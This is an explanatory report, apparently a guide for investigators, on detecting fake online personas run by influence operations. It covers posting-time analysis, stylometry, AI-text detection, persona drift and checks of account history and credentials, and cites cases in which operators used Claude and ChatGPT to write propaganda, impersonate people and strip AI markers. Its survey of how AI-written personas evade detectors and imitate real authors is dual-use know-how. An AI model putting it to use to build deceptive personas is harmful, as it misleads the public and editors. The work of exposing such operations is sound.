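- The investigator may have misread the times. Confusing a.m. with p.m. produces an error of exactly twelve hours, and many sites show times in the viewer's own time zone, so times copied from screenshots can be wrong by any number of hours.
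- The owner may schedule posts on the second account, perhaps for customers or relatives in Asia.
- Two people may share the persona. A small business in Chicago could have an employee in Dhaka who runs one of its accounts.
- The owner may have been travelling, if the two profiles cover different weeks.

The investigator can settle the first and last of these by checking the original timestamps and the dates. Replies can be used to test for scheduling, because a post scheduled in advance can't answer a stranger within minutes. If the second account replies that quickly all through the Chicago night for weeks, either a person elsewhere or a program is answering, and the claim that one Chicagoan runs both accounts is probably false. The times alone would not show whether the operator is a propagandist.

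### How many posts a profile needs

Della Negra and colleagues estimated that near-best accuracy requires from under a thousand to a few thousand comments per forum, or less than a month of activity. Their estimates were still useful with only 100 comments or ten active days, when the correlation between estimated and true time zones remained between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 would be perfect.

There is no equally well-tested figure for a single persona, but simple arithmetic gives a minimum. If a person spreads 20 posts at random over 16 waking hours, any given waking hour has about a 28% chance of being empty, so the edges of the quiet window are mostly random. With 100 posts, the chance of an empty hour falls to about 0.2%. Real posts also come in bursts. Ten replies in one argument are little better as evidence of someone's habits than one reply, so the number of different days matters as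 much as the number of posts. A hundred posts spread over several weeks is a reasonable minimum for finding a quiet window, and distinguishing neighbouring time zones would take many more. The Doppelganger accounts on X averaged barely more than one post each, too few for individual profiles, though an investigator could pool their posts and analyse the network as a crowd.

### Working weeks, holidays and clock changes

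Operators who work in an office also post less at weekends, and weekends differ between countries. Israel's working week starts on Sunday, for instance, and Friday is a day off in Bangladesh.

The best-known office of this kind was the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg. According to the American indictment of February 2018, it divided its staff into day and night shifts to post at suitable hours for US time zones, and gave them lists of American holidays. To cover nine to five in New York in winter, a clerk in St Petersburg has to work from 17:00 until 01:00. So the Agency was paying people to hide this signal years before operators could give the task to a language model.

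Public holidays can be easier to detect than working hours because the gap in posting lasts for days. For example, DFRLab found a shared gap over the Russian New Year and Orthodox Christmas on TikTok and America's Best Pics and Videos. One self-described Texan who stops posting for the first week of January may be on vacation, but if forty seemingly unconnected accounts claiming to be Texan stop and resume on the same days, they probably share an employer.

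Clock changes offer a finer test of a persona's claimed location. Chicago moves its clocks forward in March and back in November, so a genuine resident's quiet window should move from 05:00–13:00 UTC in winter to 04:00–12:00 in summer. Russia and China do not change their clocks, so a persona whose operator works fixed hours there would keep the same quiet window in UTC all year. In 2026 the American change came on 8 March and the European one on 29 March. A supposed Chicagoan whose posting times shifted on the later date would be following European clocks. Earlier research that Della Negra's team cites detected clock changes in the timing of tweets, but in whole populations. For one persona, an hour's shift is usually too small to separate from ordinary variation, and scheduling software set to Chicago time would make the change automatically.

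### Seventy newsrooms in three minutes

Several personas may each post at believable hours and still publish at the same moments. This synchrony is a coordination signal, and is evidence that they share an operator rather than that their biographies are false.

Unconnected sites rarely post at nearly the same time by chance. If two such sites each publish one article on the same subject at a random time in a 16-hour day, the probability that the articles appear within three minutes of each other is about 0.6%, and it falls steeply with each additional site. But real news sites do not publish at random times. When a news agency sends out a story, dozens of honest newspapers may post nearly the same text within minutes, so an investigator has to rule out such a shared source before treating synchrony as suspicious.

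The fake news sites of the French agency LKM Company, a case Anthropic tracks as GTG-54002, show how evidence other than posting times can help. The operation registered its domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran about 70 sites from a single software installation. It published at least 8,913 articles under the names of fictitious journalists, in about 20 languages, for audiences on six continents. Most of the X accounts that commented on the articles were created in June and July 2025, and many had AI-generated portraits.

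Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real reporting. The prompts required a fixed output format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, so that software could publish the articles unedited. The operators had the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences, added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. Anthropic concluded that the network was selling influence to clients, because it took different sides in different places.

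On 11 September 2025, near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda appeared within three minutes of each other. The operators had adjusted the tone for each region and spread the links through many X accounts at the same time. Independent newsrooms could have done something similar with an agency story, but these newsrooms had invented staff and shared a single installation. The shared installation is stronger evidence of a common operator than the timing. The inquiry grew out of continuing work on influence operations in the region and was not prompted by the timing.

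The evidence about clients is weaker. Anthropic found 318 articles about Congo, under 4% of the network's output. They typically supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and on Rwanda, and Anthropic suspected that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict. It could not confirm who had commissioned the articles and found no sign of government direction. Most of the content had little visible engagement, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

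### The Yandex strikes

An unexpected interruption at the operator's end could reveal more than a holiday does, because nobody can plan around it. If accounts that claim to be in Ohio go silent when a data centre near Moscow fails, that would be strong evidence against their stated location. In October 2026, millions of people on X saw posts claiming that something like this had happened.

Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres run by Yandex, a Russian technology company. X users were claiming within a day of the last attack that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Donald Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK, and among critics of the former US health official Anthony Fauci. According to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* (2026), six of the most widely shared posts had 6.3 million views in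 total. President Zelensky also promoted the theory.

The posts mostly relied on a real chart from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. It showed automated visits from Yandex's network at 0.4% of their recent high on 11 October. But most of that traffic comes from Yandex's search crawler, the program that reads web pages for its search engine. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, explains that "verified bots" in Cloudflare's data are automated visitors from known operators, such as crawlers, not fake accounts on X or Facebook. One version of the chart, with 674,000 views, had the Reform UK logo next to it, though the chart contained no data about the party.

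Graphika compared the claims with its own records of political communities. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities named in the posts had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had shared a chart that showed AfD activity falling by 30% and then 56% but gave no platform or source. The French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim.

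Graphika's figures rule out a collapse, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. The community's weekly total can swing by a third, so a few dozen accounts going silent would not stand out. A more direct test is to watch networks that investigators have already tied to Russia. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*, reports that LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, found no break in these networks' usual weekly pattern. That suggests the networks did not depend on the damaged data centres or had a backup, but it is not evidence that their operators are outside Russia.

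DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, observes that much of the apparent support came from people who felt that social media had become more pleasant. Users who had just read that the bots were gone would naturally notice fewer of them. A timing claim also needs a comparison with ordinary weeks. Without data from the previous 11 Sundays, a fall of 1,675 posts in a week might have looked like confirmation. Outsiders rarely have such records ready, and Holnburger notes that the data access promised by the EU's Digital Services Act is too slow for a question that arises overnight.

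### When software sets the schedule

Della Negra and colleagues call activity signals "difficult to counterfeit". This is true of a forum, because one member can't alter the habits of thousands, but much less true of a persona, whose operator may set its posting times in software.

An automated account can imitate sleep if it is simply instructed not to post during certain hours. The Two Six study found that more pro-Russian accounts on X now have a long daily silence. This is consistent with imitated sleep, although some of those accounts may be run by people who sleep during those hours. A quiet window at the right hours is therefore weak evidence that a persona is genuine. An account that posts around the clock for weeks still deserves attention, though it may be an openly automated news feed or an account that several people share.

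Scheduling can also hide the operator's hours. In Bangladesh, one man used Claude to produce fabricated news in favour of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A script placed the resulting videos in a YouTube queue a month or more ahead, so their publication times did not reveal when he was awake. Anthropic also found that Iranian operators had used Claude to write operating manuals that included schemes for when to amplify posts.

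Posts queued in advance cannot mention sudden news such as an earthquake. A persona that comments daily on politics but never responds to such news may be posting from a queue, although plenty of real people also ignore the news. Agents that read and answer posts can respond to news as it happens. The operators who impersonated an Iranian activist held live conversations with an agent's help. Such an agent might reply too evenly, as quickly at midnight as at noon, but there is little public evidence on whether this distinguishes AI-run personas from people.

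Joint activity is better evidence. The LKM sites published within the same three minutes even though software handled their output, and the network that Meta traced to Ukraine and Bulgaria posted identical narratives in quick succession. In both cases, automation made the posting times more alike because one program served all the accounts. Operators could space the posts out, and some surely do, so investigators may be catching only the careless networks this way. Spacing posts over a day would remove the three-minute coincidence but not necessarily slower patterns, such as accounts all taking up a new subject in the same week or all stopping when a contract ends. Finding these patterns requires records of many accounts over months, which most researchers outside the platforms don't have.

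## Comparing writing style and self-description

Software can make a persona's posting times believable, but investigators can still analyze everything it publishes as a sample of writing. Dana Whitlock seems to write differently on Facebook and on X. Stylometry measures such differences, so an investigator can judge how unusual they are.

### What stylometry measures

The most useful habits to compare are the ones writers don't think about. People use function words such as "the", "of", "but" and "which" at fairly steady rates whatever their subject. Analysts also count punctuation marks, word and sentence lengths, capital letters, emojis and spelling variants. If a retired nurse switches from writing about hospitals to writing about football, she will use different nouns but will probably still leave out commas in the same places.

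None of these counts means much until the analyst compares it with other authors. If "the" makes up 5% of the words on two accounts, that is no evidence of a shared author, because a great many English writers are near 5%. "Whilst" on two accounts from Ohio is much better evidence. A measure called Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows proposed in 2002, builds the comparison in. For each of n common words, the analyst takes a text's rate, subtracts the average rate in a reference group of authors and divides by the group's standard deviation. If z_i(A) is the result for word i in text A, the distance between texts A and B is

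Δ(A, B) = (|z_1(A) − z_1(B)| + … + |z_n(A) − z_n(B)|) / n

A small Δ means that both texts differ from the group in the same ways. The group has to resemble the suspects, because any two people from Ohio would look alike when compared with a group of London journalists.

Newer tools use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compute the cosine distance between two lists (one minus the cosine of the angle between them). *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six such networks on Amazon reviews of about 700 words. With the best network, two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A cut-off of 0.265 best separated the two kinds of pair. A random same-author pair would be closer than a random different-author pair about 96% of the time.

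### Short posts, other registers, other languages

Social media posts are much shorter than those reviews. Someone who uses "the" for 5% of their words would average two in a 40-word post, but about one post in eight would contain none and one in seven would contain four or more. Over a hundred such posts, or 4,000 words, the measured rate would usually fall between 4.3% and 5.7%. Investigators therefore pool an account's posts, which works only if one author wrote them all.

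People also write more formally on some platforms than on others. A real nurse may write fragments and emojis to her sister on Facebook and full sentences to strangers on X, so differences in sentence length or punctuation are weak evidence that her accounts are fake. Spelling probably varies less, though autocorrect can change it. Researchers have little data on how much one person's style varies between platforms. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, could not test imitation across genres because they lacked a collection of writing by the same people in more than one.

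Comparing writing style fails almost completely across languages. Polish, for example, has no word that works like "the". This is a bigger problem now that pro-Russian accounts on X post in more languages than they did in 2024.

Subject matter can also be mistaken for style. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write news articles from summaries alone, without samples of the journalists' writing. A program trained to recognise 50 journalists ranked the original journalist among its top five guesses 84% of the time, probably because each journalist covered different topics. A persona that campaigns for one cause on three platforms could look like a single author for the same reason.

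### One hand, or one source

A style test can help establish whether one author wrote all of a persona's accounts, or whether one source wrote for many supposedly unrelated personas. Evidence that several people wrote as Dana would count against the persona being genuine, while evidence that one source wrote for Dana and forty other personas would suggest coordination.

A decade ago, an operator might have had one employee write a fake persona's Facebook posts and another write her tweets, and their writing habits would have differed. Now a language model given the same description of the persona each time can write both. Analysts who test whether the accounts share an author will correctly find that they do, even though that author is a model. A matching style across accounts has therefore lost most of its value as evidence that a persona is genuine. A clear mismatch still deserves an explanation,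 but a fake persona's style may now be more uniform than that of a real person, who doesn't write from a description.

A model's writing habits appear in every persona it writes. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to sort reviews into seven groups, one written by humans and one by each of six models that were trying to write like particular people. Using little more than counts of words and word pairs, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among seven equal groups. Most of the words that distinguished the groups were ordinary ones such as "I've", "it's" and "don't".

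Frontier models can now do something similar without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and op-eds, and asked other models to name the lab behind each text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right for over 99% of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but for only 35% of those from the other eight labs. Fable 5.2 and two other strong models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Claude, possibly because Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's output. This is a serious weakness for investigators, because the agents that US officials described in September 2026 ran on Chinese models that anyone can download. An investigator who relied on such an attribution might send the lead to the wrong company.

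Even a correct label identifies only a lab's product, which hundreds of millions of people may use. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31% of the text in a filtered sample of the web from August 2026 was AI-generated. The fact that two accounts both sound like ChatGPT is therefore very weak evidence that they share an operator.

Traces of the operator's instructions are better evidence. If forty personas make the same three points in the same order, end on the same kind of question and misunderstand the same news story, they probably share a prompt. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tried to measure this sort of similarity in 353,223 posts and comments from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit forums. They combined scores for variety of vocabulary, bursts of posting, shared phrases and similarity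 of meaning. The Russian channel Rybar scored high on similarity of meaning but came last overall on all six events they studied, because it wrote mostly in Russian and shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels. They concluded that no single indicator is enough. They compared openly run channels and did not test whether an AI wrote the posts, so a high score may only mean that a channel copies from others.

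### Imitating a particular person

An operator who invents a persona has no existing writing style to match, but one who poses as a real activist or takes over an old account has to sound like someone whose earlier writing the public can read.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested how well nine open-weight models could imitate social media users. Each model wrote one-sentence replies to real posts in the style of 250 users on X, 492 users on Reddit and 59 clusters of similar accounts on Bluesky. The researchers then tested whether a classifier could distinguish these replies from an equal number of human ones, so guessing would be right half the time.

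When the models received a written description of the user, which is roughly what an operator's identity file contains, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time on every platform. The description made little difference compared with simply asking for a reply. Further adjustments lowered the accuracy to 70–80%. After these adjustments, hashtags and emojis no longer distinguished the models' replies on X, but average word length and hostility still did. Replies on X were the hardest to detect.

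These figures probably overstate how well an investigator would do. The classifier was trained on labelled replies from the same models it was tested on, whereas an investigator seldom knows which model an operator uses. On the other hand, most of the nine models were small, and all are old by the standards of late 2026.

Wang and colleagues used longer texts by 400 ordinary writers. They gave each of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to write next. An authorship verifier, a program that decides whether two texts have the same author, then compared the imitation with the person's actual text.

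| Genre | Verifier's accuracy on human texts | Imitations accepted, with five samples | Accepted with no samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 89% | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 89% | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit | 88% | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 91% | 17–21% | 8–10% |

As the last column shows, the verifier accepted most of the news and email texts even when the model had never seen the person's writing. Its decisions must therefore have depended largely on content or genre conventions, which makes the models' success with these texts less impressive. The models did much worse on blogs and forums, which are closer to a persona's usual output. Giving them more than five samples hardly helped.

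Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. For each of 100 people, Gupta and Ishihara gave six models available in January 2026 three of that person's reviews and asked for a fourth on another kind of product. They counted the result as a success if it fell within the same-author cut-off. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never did.

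Gemini's lead came mainly from copying. With a simple prompt, it copied 743 sentences word for word from the samples, while two halves of the same people's own reviews had only 58 exact repeats between them. Even when told not to copy, it reproduced 690. An investigator could catch that kind of impersonation with an ordinary text search if the real person's posts were public. The researchers also picked the 100 most consistent of 2,144 reviewers, and five of the six models did better with more consistent reviewers. Success rates for typical people would therefore probably be even lower.

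Research on deliberate attacks has had mixed results. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that GPT-4o failed to fool established verification methods when simply prompted to imitate people. But Gupta and Ishihara also cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks with open models succeeded up to 78% of the time.

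Imitation may be easiest when the target is already familiar to the model. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a Reddit forum, asked it for two comments in that user's style, and then had the same model guess who had written them. Among 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and had recognised from real comments, it named the target for 74 (45%). Among 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor recognised, it named none. Since the same model wrote and judged the comments, the test doesn't show that they would deceive the user's friends. The results do suggest that prolific posters are more exposed to impersonation than Dana, who has left a few hundred posts on Facebook.

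### Staying in character

Self-description is the part of a persona that readers can check without statistics. Dana, for example, says how many grandchildren she has, when she retired and what she thinks of the governor. Facts that cannot change, such as a birthplace, are the best to compare across accounts, because opinions shift. People may also contradict themselves when they joke, round numbers or hide things from strangers.

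Language models contradict themselves too, especially in long exchanges, a problem researchers call persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. One proposed explanation, described in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the instruction that sets up the persona has less influence as the conversation grows, so the model gradually returns to its default manner. An angry persona, for example, might become polite and even-handed.

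In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a second model to score persona inconsistency in three ways.

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of the persona's lines that fit its assigned identity. If P is the identity, r_t is line t of T, and J is 1 when the judge finds the two consistent and 0 when it does not, the score is (J(P, r_1) + … + J(P, r_T)) / T.
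- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines that contradict nothing the persona said earlier.
- **Question-and-answer consistency** is the share of questions about the persona, such as how it feels about crowds, for which the conversation so far implies the same answer as the identity.

The team had three small open-weight models play a chat partner, a student or a patient in therapy in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. Simulated patients tended to be "cured" after a few turns. As a chat partner, Llama-8B drifted from its assigned character but stayed coherent, scoring only 0.62 for keeping to its identity and 0.99 for not contradicting itself.

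That gap matters because investigators outside the AI companies don't have the identity file. They can approximate only one of these scores, line-to-line consistency, and seven of the nine combinations of model and role scored 0.9 or more on it. An AI company that finds the file in an operator's prompts could check the persona against it.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for lines that fitted the identity. The prompt-to-line score rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student, and the researchers reported that inconsistency fell by more than 55% overall. The scores stayed high in longer conversations. The judge's verdicts matched those of human raters in roughly three quarters to four fifths of cases, slightly more often than the human raters agreed with one another.

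*Point of Order* (2025), a study of simulated civic meetings, also found that training helped. The study used a classifier to identify which speaker a line belonged to, and training reduced the average change in the classifier's reliability between early and late turns from 0.128 to 0.080. The improvement appeared in 12 of 18 comparisons.

No published study seems to have measured drift across platforms by giving one persona accounts on several sites and scoring whether the accounts agree. Abdulhai and colleagues left even consistency across separate conversations to future work. The results may also not apply well to ordinary comments, because an operator's software can supply Dana's identity with every reply, which leaves a model few turns in which to drift from it. Drift seems more likely in long private chats, like those in which operators posed as an Iranian activist, and the other person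 in the chat is best placed to notice it.

### Marks that fade

Posts that identified their writer as an AI exposed the first well-known network of AI-written accounts. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. The search led them to 1,140 accounts that promoted dubious websites, and they named the network fox8 after one of the sites. Its software had apparently published refusals along with its other output. Yang and Menczer also found that the AI-text detectors of the time could not tell these accounts from human ones.

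Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes more than 500 pro-Russian Telegram accounts that posed as ordinary people, such as Americans living near the southern border. Some profiles accidentally included the prompts behind their replies. In December 2024, after a channel shared a video of a Peruvian police officer raiding a drug den in a Grinch costume, the accounts posted 28 indignant comments within minutes, many of them about American policy. Under an advertisement for skincare, they left 45 comments about the Israel-Hamas war and immigration. Any one of these comments could have come from a real person, but dozens of accounts making the same irrelevant point in similar phrases suggested that they shared one set of instructions. Users called the accounts bots.

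Operators remove the signs of AI writing that they know about. In the "No Bell" case, OpenAI found that a user who was probably in Russia had asked for text that read like a human journalist's work and had no em dashes, which many readers had come to treat as a sign of ChatGPT. A news website in Ghana published one of the articles after somebody had deleted an em dash without replacing it, leaving a garbled sentence. OpenAI could match the sentence to its own record of the original, but a reader in Ghana would have seen only bad editing.

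Other punctuation is also an unreliable clue. Desai and colleagues found that models recognised GPT partly by its curly quotation marks and Claude by the spaces around its dashes. A website's formatting can change either one, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

### "Fish Food"

In the operation OpenAI named "Fish Food", a user linked to Rybar requested seven tweets in a single prompt. This is the clearest published example of one source writing for many accounts.

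Of the six tweets that reached X, the one with more than 150,000 views came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the one with 57 views came from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that audience size probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Six tweets are too few to prove this, but they all came from the same prompt, so a better model or a different campaign does not explain the difference in views.

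Four Telegram accounts posted comments from another batch. Two of them quoted the other two, so readers would have seen what looked like people responding to one another. In a third batch, the user supplied an article from REST Media, an outlet researchers have tied to Rybar, and three Telegram channels posted comments linking to the article.

An outside investigator would have struggled to trace these tweets to ChatGPT through stylometry. One tweet per account is far too little text, and pooling each account's posts would probably not have helped enough, because the accounts also seem to have published material that ChatGPT had not written. OpenAI had the generated texts and searched for exact matches, a simpler and much stronger method. That search would also have failed if the operators had reworded each tweet by hand.

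### AI-text detectors on short posts

Detectors have become very good at distinguishing fully AI-written documents from human ones. Desai and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English documents known to be human-written, and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none. Both caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. However, documents in the collection averaged about 750 words, and the false-positive figures cover only English.

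AI-written posts are harder to detect when they are short. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), the best detector's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks AI-written posts above human ones, improved by about 7.5% as posts grew from 50 characters to more than 150. The platform made little difference, but posts from larger models were harder to detect than posts from smaller ones.

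*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) gives the best available estimate of how often detectors catch AI-written posts in several languages, about three quarters. This is the average for three multilingual detectors on posts that models had tailored to particular groups and platforms. Detection was slightly worse in Ukrainian (72%) than in English, German and Slovenian (75%). It depended far more on how well the text suited its platform, falling from 93% for the worst-tailored posts to 67% for the best, so the detectors are most likely to miss competent operators.

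A detector's errors on human writing are harder to measure on the real web, because nobody can be sure whether a person wrote an ordinary web page. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), researchers set their detectors to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark and found higher rates on real web text, though they note that their method overstates these errors. Even at a 1% error rate, a large share of the flagged comments can be human. If a thread has 10,000 comments, 200 of them AI-written, a detector that catches three quarters of the AI-written comments will flag 150 of them along with 98 human ones.

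Judging whole accounts helps, because at those error rates a hundred AI-written posts would produce about 75 flags and a hundred posts by a typical person about one. But someone who writes formulaic English may be falsely flagged many times. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that the detectors of the time wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. The near-zero error rates of 2026 may not hold for an immigrant writing 30-word comments in a second language.

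Even when a detector correctly identifies AI-written text, an investigator can wrongly conclude that the person is fake. Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 recent peer reviews from journals that publish the reviewers' names, and Pangram labelled 770 of them as AI-generated. Those reviewers were real scientists who had apparently let a model do the writing. A real Dana might do the same if she had arthritis or if her first language were Portuguese.

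## Checking account history and credentials

Investigators can compare a persona's claims about its past with facts that don't depend on who writes its posts. For Dana Whitlock, these include when her accounts were opened and whether Ohio licensed her as a nurse.

### Working backwards through an account

Creation dates are the quickest detail to check, and both X profiles and Facebook Pages display them. Different dates on different platforms mean little, because people join sites years apart. Matching dates among accounts with no stated connection are more informative. Examples include the six "Trolling Stone" Pages, which all opened within two days, and the new Blogspot and YouTube accounts in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. A date can also contradict a biography, as when a "long-established" local newspaper has a two-month-old web address.

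The next step is to read the oldest surviving posts and look for long silences and abrupt changes of topic or language. Dana's X account switched from posting about Brazilian football in Portuguese to posting about American life in English. If one person made that change, there would probably be some overlap, such as a few bilingual months or old friends who kept replying. A new owner is more likely if the language, subject and contacts all changed at once.

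Name changes can confirm this. Facebook lists a Page's former names, while X gives only the number of changes. An old name is useful because web archives and other people's replies may still contain it. The same sources help with deleted posts, because other people's replies usually stay up after someone clears an account.

The next step is a reverse image search for other copies of the persona's photograph. The earliest copy matters most. A portrait that appeared years ago under another name is strong evidence against the persona. Finding no earlier copy is weak evidence either way, since neither a private snapshot nor an AI-generated face will produce results.

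Checking a claimed job or degree takes the most work. The investigator needs a record that would exist if the claim were true and that the operator does not control. For Dana, this would be Ohio's public register of nursing licences. Suppose a search finds nothing for 95% of invented Ohio nurses and for 5% of genuine ones, who may be licensed under a maiden name. A missing record then has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of Dana being invented. If Dana called herself a "freelance writer", no register would list her even if she were genuine, so finding no trace of her career would be much weaker evidence.

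### An ordinary person's uneven history

A real Dana might have opened her Facebook account in 2009 to see pictures of a nephew, ignored it for six years and come back when she retired. Her Instagram account could be a few months old because a grandchild set it up. On X she might have posted eleven times in eight years and then daily during a school board dispute. She could have changed her username after a divorce and deleted old posts before a job interview.

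That history has a late start, a long gap, a sudden new topic, a rename and missing posts, so a checklist would flag her account five times. But each oddity has its own cause and date, and other people's posts support some of the explanations. For example, relatives tagged her in photographs during the gap. A thin or patchy history is more suspicious when many supposedly unrelated accounts share the same one.

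### "Farmtown5" and Dr Manuel Godsin

The operation that OpenAI calls "No Bell" failed several of these checks. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that probably belonged to someone in Russia. The user generated articles and posts about African politics, mostly prompting in English but sometimes pasting in a manager's instructions in Russian. The operation is named after an article that proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said would antagonise Donald Trump's team.

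Some of the posts appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. Facebook's public record showed that one of them, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally named "Farmtown5". OpenAI inferred from this that the operators had acquired the Page from an unrelated supplier. A Kenyan newsroom that started its own Page would be unlikely to call it Farmtown5, although Pages often change names for good reasons. The Pages brought the operators few followers. One had about 3,000 when Meta removed it, and three new ones had almost none.

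The operation did better with long articles on African news websites. Many carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen and worked for the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI's investigators searched Norway's national research repository and the Bergen University Library for his name and found nothing. They also found a picture that web articles presented as Godsin on a Russian networking site for lawyers, in the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The picture was apparently posted on the site in the 2010s.

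The library searches and the photograph test different parts of the claim. A library search can miss a real scholar whose thesis is old or whose name is spelled differently, though it would be unusual for both catalogues to miss one. The photograph is harder to explain innocently, because the student was using it years before the articles appeared. This does not implicate the student, since anyone could have copied the picture.

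Godsin also had a publication record of 53 articles. An editor who searched for his name might have taken them as proof of a busy career, though they all came from the persona itself. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed apart from the byline. Articles under his name accused the British charity Crisis Action of fomenting protests in South Africa and praised Russia's presence in the Central African Republic. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale because mainstream news sites had carried the articles.

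### An institute made of other people's work

Investigators can also check the history of institutions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examines the International Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli think tank whose AI-generated analysts Meta also described. The institute's web address dates from February 2025. Its website claimed experts including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and the institute published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

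OpenAI's investigators reviewed 36 articles linked to the institute's experts, published between September 2025 and May 2026, and found that 34 were copies of material from elsewhere online. Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford, wrote one about the China-Pakistan economic corridor, but the institute credited it to a professor at Nottingham. It attributed another, on migration, to Kate Howell, supposedly of the Migration Policy Institute in Washington. The real Kate Howell is a professor of food chemistry in Australia, and the photograph on her author page was identical to one from a 2017 conference. One of the article's actual authors is Kate Hooper, so whoever built the page may have confused the two women.

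Checking only whether the expert exists would have missed the error in this case, because Howell has a real career, a real photograph and years of independent records. An investigator could have caught it by comparing her field with the article's subject, by asking her or, most quickly, by searching for a sentence from the article.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the institute's website, and told it to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They used it little for the website itself, where the articles still contained such clues. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. The promotional posts led OpenAI to the rest of the campaign, which it placed at the lower end of Category Three.

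OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. Meeting a representative in person therefore does not show who controls an organisation. In another Russian operation, a research centre in Latin America employed local people who apparently did not know who they were working for.

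### "Bogus Bylines"

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed an Iranian network that it named "Bogus Bylines". The operators had placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen publications under seven invented names, including Ervin B. Hoskins, Sophia Gonzalez and Michael Harrison. Most of the seven were supposedly American freelance writers, and the operators had not invented an institution for them.

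The earliest article dates from July 2025, and publication sped up in March 2026 after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators gave ChatGPT their English drafts and a publication's submission guidelines, approved its revisions and then asked it for a covering email to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote Harrison's professional biography.

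The invented writers had enough online history to pass a casual search. Harrison had accounts on Medium, X and Facebook, and Hoskins had accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Each published article became a credential for the next pitch. The number of Hoskins's accounts alone would have reassured an editor, but opening them could have revealed that their location information pointed to Iran, which conflicted with his American biography.

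David Adlerstein, publisher of the *Port St. Joe Star*, a Florida weekly, ran a Hoskins column without checking the author. He thought it suited his readers and trusted PeaceVoice, the organisation that sent it, which had supplied the paper for years. PeaceVoice, which says it knew nothing of the deception, has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. The new rules may help, but they would not stop an invented author whose articles a human had written.

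Sometimes a persona's name was a lead. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the name "Michael Harrison" had already attracted attention in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. OpenAI found articles by the network as late as October, so exposing one name did not end the operation.

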